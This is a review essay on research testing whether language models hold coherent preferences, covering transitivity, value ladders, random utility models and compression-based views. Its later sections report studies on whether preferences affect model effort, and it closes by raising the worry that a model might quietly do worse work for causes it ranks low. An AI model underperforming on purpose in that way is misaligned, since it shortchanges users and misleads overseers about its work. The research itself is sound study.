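Tak and colleagues ask each question with the options in both orders. They count an answer that changes with the order, or an answer of "undecidable", as a violation of completeness. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reuses the Thurstonian method, instead counts an unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. A model that refused to choose would therefore fail Tak and colleagues' test, but the Thurstonian method would record it as indifferent.

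### Is the inconsistency only noise?

Other researchers have adopted Mazeika and colleagues' method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, collected answers on all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios and measured coherence by how well a Thurstonian model fit them. Chawla and colleagues object that this approach assumes that the language model has one underlying ranking and that any cycles are noise.

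To test that assumption, they compared models' choices between accident victims with a null model in which each victim has a score, and the probability of choosing one victim over another depends only on the gap between their scores. This implies *strong stochastic transitivity*: if an agent usually chooses x over y and y over z, it must choose x over z at least as often as either of those choices. GPT-OSS 20B violated this condition. Such violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt and the order of the options fixed, so averaging over different prompts doesn't explain them.

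A violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't by itself refute the Thurstonian model, because that model gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. Then

P(x over y) = Φ(1) ≈ 84%

P(y over z) = Φ(0.25) ≈ 60%

P(x over z) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%

The last figure is below 84%, so these choices violate the condition even though a Thurstonian model generated them. But a Thurstonian model cannot produce a cycle of majority choices, such as the one involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman, whatever its variances, because the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

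### Value ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' events and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making seven-step ladders. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the greatest happiness of someone's life. They then had models choose between each step and each of the same 30 other statements, with ten trials in each order, for a total of about 420,000 answers from each of 16 model configurations.

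If a model prefers each step to the one below, it should never choose a higher step less often than a lower one over the same alternative. If it does, that implies a cycle in its preferences. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a summary from the authors' laboratory, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared ten minutes of human happiness with saving an alligator. The model chose happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

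On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never fell. Reasoning before answering helped most models for which Ajayi and colleagues tested both modes:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

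When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, models picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Badly written ladders therefore probably don't explain the failures, although Ajayi and colleagues accept that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to distinguish.

The score is very strict, because a whole sequence fails if the measured probability falls even slightly from one step to the next. If a model chose two neighbouring steps with the same true probability of 50%, and its answers were independent, the higher step would have a lower measured probability 44% of the time by chance. Chance explains less than this calculation suggests, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer each time, and most of the measured probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

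A model can also pass by ignoring the ladder. If it always saves the alligator, its seven scores are equal and it passes. Opus 4.6 had the best result, but its scores were nearly flat on average, and with reasoning it showed a statistically significant trend in only 58.0% of sequences. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed one in 86.1%, although its scores fell at some point in about three-quarters of its sequences. Part of Opus's lead may come from comparisons that the steps of the ladder hardly affected.

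A tester could excuse every fall by labelling each step with the alternative it competes against, but the test would then rule out nothing.

A related problem arises when the type of question varies. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function, measured in money, can fit a model's answers to several types of question, and finds the answers inconsistent. Someone could still call the model coherent by giving each type of question its own utility function, but then we couldn't use the prices the model names to predict its choices.

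### The four axioms, with and without reasoning

Tak and colleagues test each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms separately. The models they test include small open ones, such as Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. The outcomes are mostly sums of money, sometimes with a date, and moral acts such as telling a lie to save someone's life.

For transitivity, the model compares every pair in a set of three options. It is allowed to answer "Indifferent", so an agent that always gave that answer would pass. For continuity, the model chooses between a certain $20 and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As the researchers raise p from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, the model should switch to the lottery and never switch back. For independence, they add the same chance of a third prize to both options and check whether the model's choice stays the same.

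Models that reasoned before answering scored higher across several families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. Prompting Qwen3 to feel an emotion such as fear, or altering its internal activations to induce one, lowered its score modestly.

The questions on continuity and independence tell the model to maximise its money. This fixes the right answers in advance. In the continuity example, the lottery is worth more on average when

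30p + 10(1 − p) > 20, or p > ½

A model that gets this wrong has made a mistake in arithmetic or ignored an instruction. Reasoning should help with both, so the improvement on these two axioms is little evidence of what the model would prefer without the instruction. The tests of transitivity and completeness are more informative, because their questions don't always give the model a goal. A tester could count answers that change with the order of the options as coherent by making an option's position part of the outcome, but that is hard to justify.

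### Seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. They took the wrongs from a study by Clifford and colleagues and used its severity ratings to sort them into six levels, each with one wrong for every principle. They asked about all 21 pairs at each level, in both orders.

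They tested Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so sampling noise played no part. Five models, six levels and two orders gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities. The researchers judged each set by three standards:

- The *weak utility model* requires one ranking such that the agent chooses the higher-ranked option at least half the time in every pair. 36 of the 60 sets passed.
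- The *high certainty model* requires the agent to follow one ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair. Eight sets passed.
- The *random utility model* allows the agent to draw a new ranking for each choice, with fixed probabilities. Thirteen sets passed.

GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets passing the weak standard and six passing the high-certainty one. Wasson and colleagues describe the overall results as evidence of weak and unstable rankings, but 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven outcomes can be ranked in 7! = 5,040 ways, while there are 2²¹ (about two million) possible patterns of favourites across their 21 pairs. An agent that picked its favourite in each pair at random would therefore pass the weak standard only 0.24% of the time.

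The order of the options is a more serious problem. Swapping the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. For example, Grok rated the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second-least bad in the other.

A preference for one position could produce a ranking where none exists. Suppose a tester always lists authority before fairness and fairness before loyalty. A model that always answers "1" then appears to rank the principles in that order. If the tester swaps the options, the model appears to hold the reverse ranking. It would pass all three standards both times.

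Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging can hide cycles. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for three wrongs:

| | x over y | y over z | z over x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Swapped order | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 35% |

Each of the first two rows contains a cycle, but x ranks above y and y above z in the averages. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random-utility standards. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets.

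Averaging treats mild and severe violations of loyalty as the same outcome. The main test treats each described wrong as a separate outcome, which is easier to defend. A tester could overturn a failure in the main test by counting the same wrong as a different outcome whenever it is paired with a different wrong, since some wrongs may seem worse next to certain others.

### What random error can excuse

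Wasson and colleagues' standards give very different verdicts on the same answers, so the choice of error model matters as much as the choice of outcomes. With three options, the random utility model requires

1 ≤ P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

The standards then judge some simple patterns as follows:

| x over y | y over z | z over x | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
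|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

An agent that tosses a coin for every choice passes two of the three standards, because these error models can represent random choice as indifference or as a constantly changing ranking. Economists, by contrast, use random choice as the typical example of incoherence when they calculate a budget test's power.

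The random utility model also allows a mild cycle. If an agent is equally likely to use the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, it chooses x over y, y over z and z over x two-thirds of the time each. An agent that switched at random between three motives with these rankings would therefore pass a test based on this model. This is a serious limitation for testing whether an AI has one set of goals or several. The Thurstonian model rules out this and every other cycle of majority choices.

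But the Thurstonian model can fit part of a cycle because it gives each option its own variance. Suppose an agent always chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. If all three variances are equal, the best fit gives the options equal means and predicts 50% for every pair. If x has an enormous variance, which amounts to assuming that its value is extremely unstable, the model can predict the choice of y over z almost perfectly and still give about 50% for the two choices that involve x.

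In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) reused Mazeika and colleagues' method to check whether fine-tuning had damaged models' preferences. They measured coherence as the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. The score is 1 if every fitted preference is certain and 0 if every one is even. With equal variances, the agent with the perfect cycle scores 0, as does an agent that chooses by coin toss. A low score could therefore mean indifference, random answers or firm cycles.

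Users also control part of a language model's randomness through a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so it chooses an option with a 60% probability every time. The weak utility standard tests whether these fixed choices form a ranking. At higher temperatures, the same model sometimes gives the other answer, and a tester may call that an error even though the model is working normally.

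### Eighteen watches

Even so, choices from a large enough set of menus can refute the random utility model. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose an Apple Watch from menus drawn from a set of 18. The 8,807 menus included every pair and triple and 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model chose 2,000 times from each menu, or about 17.6 million times per model, and the researchers shuffled the options every time.

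The test treated a watch with a given size, colour and price as the same outcome whatever else was on the menu. The random utility model lets an agent use any mixture of the 18! possible rankings, but it implies that adding a watch to a menu can't make another watch more likely to be chosen. Suppose an agent chooses watch A 40% of the time from a menu of A and B, but 55% of the time from a menu of A, B and C. Any ranking that puts A first among the three also puts A above B, so under the model the agent should choose A over B at least 55% of the time.

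Neither model's choices fitted any mixture of rankings. Chang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance from the observed choice probabilities to the nearest probabilities that such a mixture could produce. The distance was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.22 for DeepSeek. If the misfit were the same size on every menu and always involved only two watches, making the choices fit would require moving about 10 percentage points from one watch to the other on each menu for GPT-6 Luna, and about 5 for DeepSeek.

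DeepSeek's smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean more stable preferences, because an agent that chose every watch on a menu with equal probability would have a distance of zero. DeepSeek also had a wider confidence interval (5.5 to 9.0, against 11.9 to 14.8 for the other model), although both models made the same number of choices. This suggests that DeepSeek's choices were spread more evenly over the watches.

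Redescribing the options, which made the choices of Sen's polite guest consistent, might help here too. If a model likes the second-cheapest watch on a menu, adding a cheaper one can make it choose the formerly cheapest watch more often. Describing watches by price rank could then explain choices that no ranking of the watches themselves can. The model's choices could still be tested under that description, because every menu has a second-cheapest watch.

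### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What counts as one outcome | Treatment of order | Random error allowed | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | An event, in every pair | Averaged, so a flip is a tie | Independent variation in each utility | Cycles in under 1% of triples for the largest models | Merging lives saved in different countries |
| Chawla and colleagues | An accident victim, in every pair | Held fixed as a check | Depends only on the gap in scores | Violations beyond noise | Labelling each victim with the alternative |
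| Ajayi and colleagues | A ladder step, with higher steps better | Averaged | None in the main score | 59.5% of sequences never fall | Labelling each step with the alternative |
| Tak and colleagues | A prize or a moral act | A flip is a failure | None | Reasoning models comply more often | Labelling options with their position |
| Wasson and colleagues | One described wrong | Each order tested separately | Three standards | 36, 8 or 13 of 60 sets pass | Labelling each wrong with the one beside it |
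| Chang and colleagues | A watch, on every menu | Shuffled | Any mixture of rankings | Both models fail | Possibly, describing watches by price rank |

These studies all score single answers about described options. None follows an agent through a multi-step task, where the tester would also have to decide whether outcomes are states, histories or something in between.

The studies disagree about whether the order of the options is part of the outcome. When a model answers "A" both before and after the two options are swapped, Mazeika and colleagues record a tie, Tak and colleagues record a failure, and Wasson and colleagues record two separate sets of preferences. More data from the same models wouldn't settle which interpretation is right, but offering slightly better versions of one option would help show whether the model is indifferent.

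Wasson and colleagues got their figures of 36, 8 and 13 from the same language models and outcomes, so the figures differ only because of the error model.

Mazeika and colleagues' results differ from those of Ajayi and colleagues mainly because of their methods. Both used nearly the same question, and the ladders start from the same events. But a random triple might contain an asteroid strike, a kayak and a reduction in poverty, which are easy to rank, whereas neighbouring steps of a ladder are close together and harder to rank. Ajayi and colleagues also count a whole sequence as failed if it contains a single fall. A model could therefore have very few cycles in random triples and still do badly on the ladders.

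The two groups may disagree about scale partly because they tested different models. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from half a billion to more than 405 billion parameters. Ajayi and colleagues' clearest evidence against an effect of scale is that GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence about the wider trend, because it involves only two recent models from one company, which may also have been trained differently. Running the ladders on Mazeika and colleagues' original models would show whether coherence on close comparisons also rises with scale.

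## Can simplicity or prediction replace a fixed list of outcomes?

All of those studies fixed their outcomes before looking at the answers. A tester could instead try several lists of outcomes afterwards and keep the one that describes the agent's choices most briefly, or the one that best predicts choices the tester hasn't seen. A list with a new outcome for every choice would fit all the choices, but it would do badly by either standard.

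### Utilities as compression

Shah suggests reading von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten options make 45 pairs, so writing down the agent's choice from each pair takes 45 bits, one for each answer. If the choices are transitive, a ranking contains the same information. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, so picking one out takes

log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits

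A ranking saves more space as the number of options grows. For the 50 accident victims, recording every pairwise choice takes 1,225 bits, while a ranking takes about 214. If the options include lotteries, a full record of choices would be infinitely long, but a utility function still needs only one number per outcome.

Ten options form 45 two-option menus, so labelling each option with its menu produces 90 outcomes. The utility function then has to record which of the two outcomes on each menu is better. These 45 facts are independent, so recording them takes 45 bits, the same number needed to list the agent's choices directly.

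If an agent mostly follows a ranking, we can describe its choices with the ranking and a list of exceptions. The list takes log₂(46) ≈ 5.5 bits to state the number of exceptions, plus more bits to identify the pairs. The total is 44.5 bits with four exceptions and 47.5 with five, so the ranking shortens the description only if it gets at least 41 of the 45 choices right.

The same calculation can determine whether a context matters, so researchers don't have to decide in advance whether it is part of the outcome. Suppose the agent chooses from all 45 pairs in two contexts and follows a ranking in each. If the two rankings disagree about four pairs, describing the choices with one ranking and four exceptions takes 49.6 bits, slightly less than the 50.1 bits for two separate rankings. If they disagree about five pairs, one ranking with exceptions takes 53.7 bits, so treating the contexts as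 different gives a shorter description.

But a short description needn't involve preferences. "Always pick the first option listed" takes only a few bits and can account for all 45 answers. In the discussion of Shah's essay, a co-author of the reward-modelling plan argued that no physically possible AI could follow an arbitrary policy. After 300 yes-or-no observations there are about 10⁹⁰ possible histories, and a table with a response to each wouldn't fit in the universe, so real AIs must have much shorter descriptions than such a table. Shah answered that a robot that twitches at random has a short description too. So a tester has to compare the best description in terms of goals with the best one that doesn't mention goals.

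### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps us predict the system's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps what the system has observed and done to its next action. An "agent" has a utility function and usually takes the best action according to that function. Starting from even odds, an observer uses Bayes' rule to work out which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

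A thermostat is a borderline case, because its mechanism ("heat when the room is too cold") and its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") have about equally short descriptions. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is much easier to describe as an agent with the goal of winning than by the huge list of numbers that makes up its mechanism.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. Devices could react only to the square in front of them and their own last move. Agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by over 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. An agent was also the better explanation when the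 triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though it needed only 36.

In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but then turned round and went to the green one. The odds favour a device by about a trillion to one if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but they favour an agent by hundreds of trillions to one if its goal can change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Allowing the goal to change resembles putting dates on outcomes, except that each change makes the agent explanation less probable. At step 20, for example, a switch among four goals makes it up to 21 × 4 = 84 times less probable. A tester who penalises changes in this way doesn't have to forbid them.

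The result depends heavily on the short list of goals. If "keep running in circles" were a fifth goal, describing the system as an agent would explain the circular run very well. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider every goal a computer program could express, giving longer programs less weight. But a device's program can contain a general procedure for pursuing goals, so describing an agent as a device never takes a much longer program than describing it as an agent. Penalising devices for slow computation weakens this effect, but if agents' planning isn't penalised too, everything may look like an agent. The paper suggests compensating by counting the length of each utility function twice, so a 10-bit function would have a weight of 1/2²⁰ instead of 1/2¹⁰. That may be sensible, but the observed behaviour doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

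### Goals that beat random guessing

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) keeps Dennett's standard but restricts what the goal may be about. The tester picks some variables, such as whether a mouse gets its cheese, and considers utility functions that depend only on them. The score is how much better the best of these functions predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

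Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction from the goal "get the cheese" gives each correct move a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the score is

0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the method also fits how reliably the agent pursues its goal.

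If utility may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by leaving those actions out of the chosen variables. For example, when utility depends only on whether the cheese gets eaten, a robot whose twitches have no effect on the cheese scores zero.

This restriction is a problem for tests that ask a language model to choose between described events. When the model chooses the kayak over the cash, no one receives a kayak, and its answer usually affects only the text. The paper warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. To apply the measure, a tester would have to place the model in a setting where its choices have effects beyond the text, or treat the described events as real.

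The choice of variables still matters when actions are excluded. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a grid without falling off a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. But when the method could search for the best utility function, the score stayed high. Because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the official goal did. The search had in effect split "reaching the goal" into several outcomes.

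### Preferences or mistakes?

A utility function predicts behaviour only together with an account of how well the agent pursues it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour doesn't determine how to divide the explanation between the two. The agent that pays three pennies to get back its own apple might:

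- want to keep its pennies, but trade badly;
- enjoy the round trip, and trade perfectly;
- hate the round trip, and always choose what it likes least.

The last explanation is absurd, but it is barely longer than the one before it, because it only reverses the sign of the utility function and replaces "best" with "worst". MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both explanations the same score.

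Mindermann and Armstrong also show that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead to very bad decisions. An account of someone's real wishes and mistakes contains more information than their behaviour alone. A wrong account that treats every action as intended needs only the behaviour, so it may well be simpler. An assistant that relied on the wrong account would help its user repeat the mistakes.

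One critic replied that the argument may prove too much, because a similar argument would seem to show that simplicity can't tell physicists how to divide their explanations of events between laws and starting conditions. A defender could accept this and say that simplicity may be enough to predict what people do but not to find out what they want, since the shortest program that predicts a person might not represent wishes at all.

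A tester can look for evidence by giving the agent more time to think. The round trip should then become rarer if it was a mistake, but not if the agent enjoys it. Tak and colleagues found that models comply with the axioms more often when they reason first, which fits the explanation that the round trip was a mistake. But this reading assumes that reasoning removes errors and leaves preferences unchanged. Mindermann and Armstrong say that we need some simple assumption of this sort, and that it can't be derived from observation alone.

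A tester who only wants to forecast behaviour can leave the division unsettled, so long as the forecasts are right.

### Forecasting more of the same

Forecasting also penalises needless splitting of outcomes. If an agent follows a ranking of ten options, a tester can use the nine choices between neighbours to predict the other 36. If the outcomes are labelled by menu, the tester can predict none of the 36 from those nine. A utility function that varies with the context can predict further choices in contexts where the tester has already observed some, but not in a new context. A tester can therefore limit distinctions to those that improve the forecasts.

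*Held-out* choices are those the tester sets aside before fitting. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcome domains were political policies, saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, and saving animals of various species. Each domain had 136 to 168 outcomes, and the researchers held out 5% of the pairs. The fitted utilities correctly predicted the model's choice in 94.4% of held-out pairs on average, and in at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

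Some of those pairs were easy to predict because outcomes about saving lives included a number, and all seven models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group. Outcomes about policies had no such numbers, but average accuracy on them was still 92.1%. This is good evidence that a single ranking describes each model's answers to questions of this kind. The held-out questions had the same format as the others, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking applies outside that format.

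### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman next tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They asked each model to enter a writing competition and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one piece for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

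Three other language models judged each pair of pieces without knowing the prizes. They saw the pieces in both orders, and the majority decided. There were 8,400 comparisons, of which a little over half were ties. The researchers left the ties out of the results and ran three further comparisons to check that the models could vary the quality of their work:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
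|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The direct request produced clearly better work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the high-ranked prize did so in none. A larger utility gap between the two prizes didn't reliably produce a larger gap in quality, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

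A coherent agent could in principle behave like this. If effort has no downside for the agent, any prize better than no prize justifies full effort, whether the prize is one jellyfish or a thousand people. But these models weren't making full effort. Their work was no better with high-ranked prizes than with the standard prompt, and the direct request had produced much better work than that prompt. The models also don't seem to have ignored the sentence about the prize, since harmful causes made their work worse. But that effect is weak evidence that they were weighing outcomes, because Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that training had probably taught models to avoid.

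Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent answers to preference questions are no evidence that the preferences motivate a model elsewhere. Their result counts against three assumptions taken together, any of which could be false: that the model values the outcomes as it said, that a funded rescue is the same outcome as a rescue in a question, and that the model expects better writing to make the rescue more likely. In *do llms have desires*, a forum discussion of the experiment, a reader noted that it is hard to tell a model that lives depend on its essay and keep the scenario realistic.

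A tester could distinguish between these explanations by letting the model choose between two prizes before it starts writing. If it chose according to its earlier ranking, the outcomes would have carried over to the competition, but valuing a prize would not be leading the model to work for it. If it chose differently, the tester would have reason to treat the outcomes in the two settings as distinct. Treating them as distinct would preserve the model's coherence, but the tester could then no longer use the original ranking to predict anything about the competition.

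### From advice to performance

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested several kinds of behaviour with the same preferences. They asked five unnamed models to choose between 72 entities, and then used those entities as possible recipients of donations. A correlation of 1 in this table means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

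| What the preferences had to predict | Rank correlation across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's own direct ranking of 36 entities | 0.91–0.92 |
| Which of two entities it tells a user to donate to | 0.94–0.98 |
| How it would divide $100,000 | 0.80–0.91 |
| How rarely it refuses to give donation advice | 0.57–0.83 |

The models gave this advice in separate conversations and were not told to act on their preferences. But asking where to donate is very close to asking which entity is better. The prompt for pairs also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

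Slama and colleagues then asked the models yes-or-no questions about short texts, telling them that correct answers would earn money for an entity. Two models were more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, though for one of them accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model leaned the other way, and two showed no clear pattern. The researchers found no effect in longer tasks that required tools, including security puzzles, but they used only ten entities and could have missed a small effect.

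Training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when they are working for a user. If so, the preferences might reappear in a model with weaker helpfulness training. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, which shape what a model recommends but not how hard it works. Slama and colleagues consider both explanations, but their data don't show which is correct.

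*Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models persist for different lengths of time in a task that leads to a donation, depending on who will receive it. This doesn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result, because a model might persist longer without writing better, but it means that a tester shouldn't generalise from their four writing tasks to all kinds of effort.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences and decision errors together, using only models' answers to questions, and then predicts how the models will play games. It compares predicted and actual results in the last round, when a player has no later moves to plan for. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the model itself ended up with. Planning can't explain this mismatch, so either the preferences or the pattern of errors must have differed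 between the questions and the games.

### Two sets of beliefs behind the same behaviour

Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour in one setting may not determine what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows what the agent is maximising, that the agent always takes the best action by its own beliefs, and that those beliefs are correct about the effects of its actions in training. Even then, the agent could have any beliefs about other settings that fit what happened in training.

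One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. In training, two-fifths of patients have good blood pressure. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives everyone good blood pressure. It could hold either of two sets of beliefs about how often each treatment would succeed there:

| Patients | Beliefs 1: A | Beliefs 1: B | Beliefs 2: A | Beliefs 2: B |
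|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good pressure without the drug (2/5) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Good pressure only with the drug (3/5) | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose B with the first set of beliefs and A with the second. Both sets fit everything that happened in training, because nobody there had taken the drug.

Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling out a choice. In a case like this one, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A only if, in training,

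P(good pressure and B succeeds) + P(good pressure and A fails) > 1

Here the sum is 2/5 + 1/5 = 3/5, so the observer can't rule out A. Neither probability can exceed the share of training patients with good blood pressure, so the condition can hold only if that share is more than half. This means the new clinic must resemble most of the training cases for the condition to hold.

An observer can narrow the possibilities by asking the AI about its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then find the losses assigned to outcomes that best explain the decision given those probabilities. This helps only if the model acts on the probabilities it reports, which also needs to be tested.

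### What the tester still has to choose

A tester who relies on simplicity can do without a fixed list of outcomes but must choose a language in which to measure the length of descriptions. In a language with a short word for "apple on a Tuesday", an agent that cares about Tuesdays has simple preferences. Changing the language alters any description's length by at most the length of a translation program, which is fixed, so the choice matters less as the data grow. A ranking of ten options saves only 23 bits, which a 30-bit translation program could cancel, while a ranking of the 50 accident victims saves about 1,000. The tester must also decide which explanations without goals to consider, and more data won't settle how to separate preferences from mistakes.

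A tester who relies on prediction has to choose the situations in which the forecasts must succeed. Those situations should resemble the uses the tester cares about, but some of the most important ones are too dangerous to stage. Slama and colleagues' results suggest that simple preference questions are a good guide to whether a model will give biased advice. Such questions have so far been poor predictors of the quality of a model's work, so a tester who worries that the model will quietly do worse work for people or causes it ranks low should measure the work itself.
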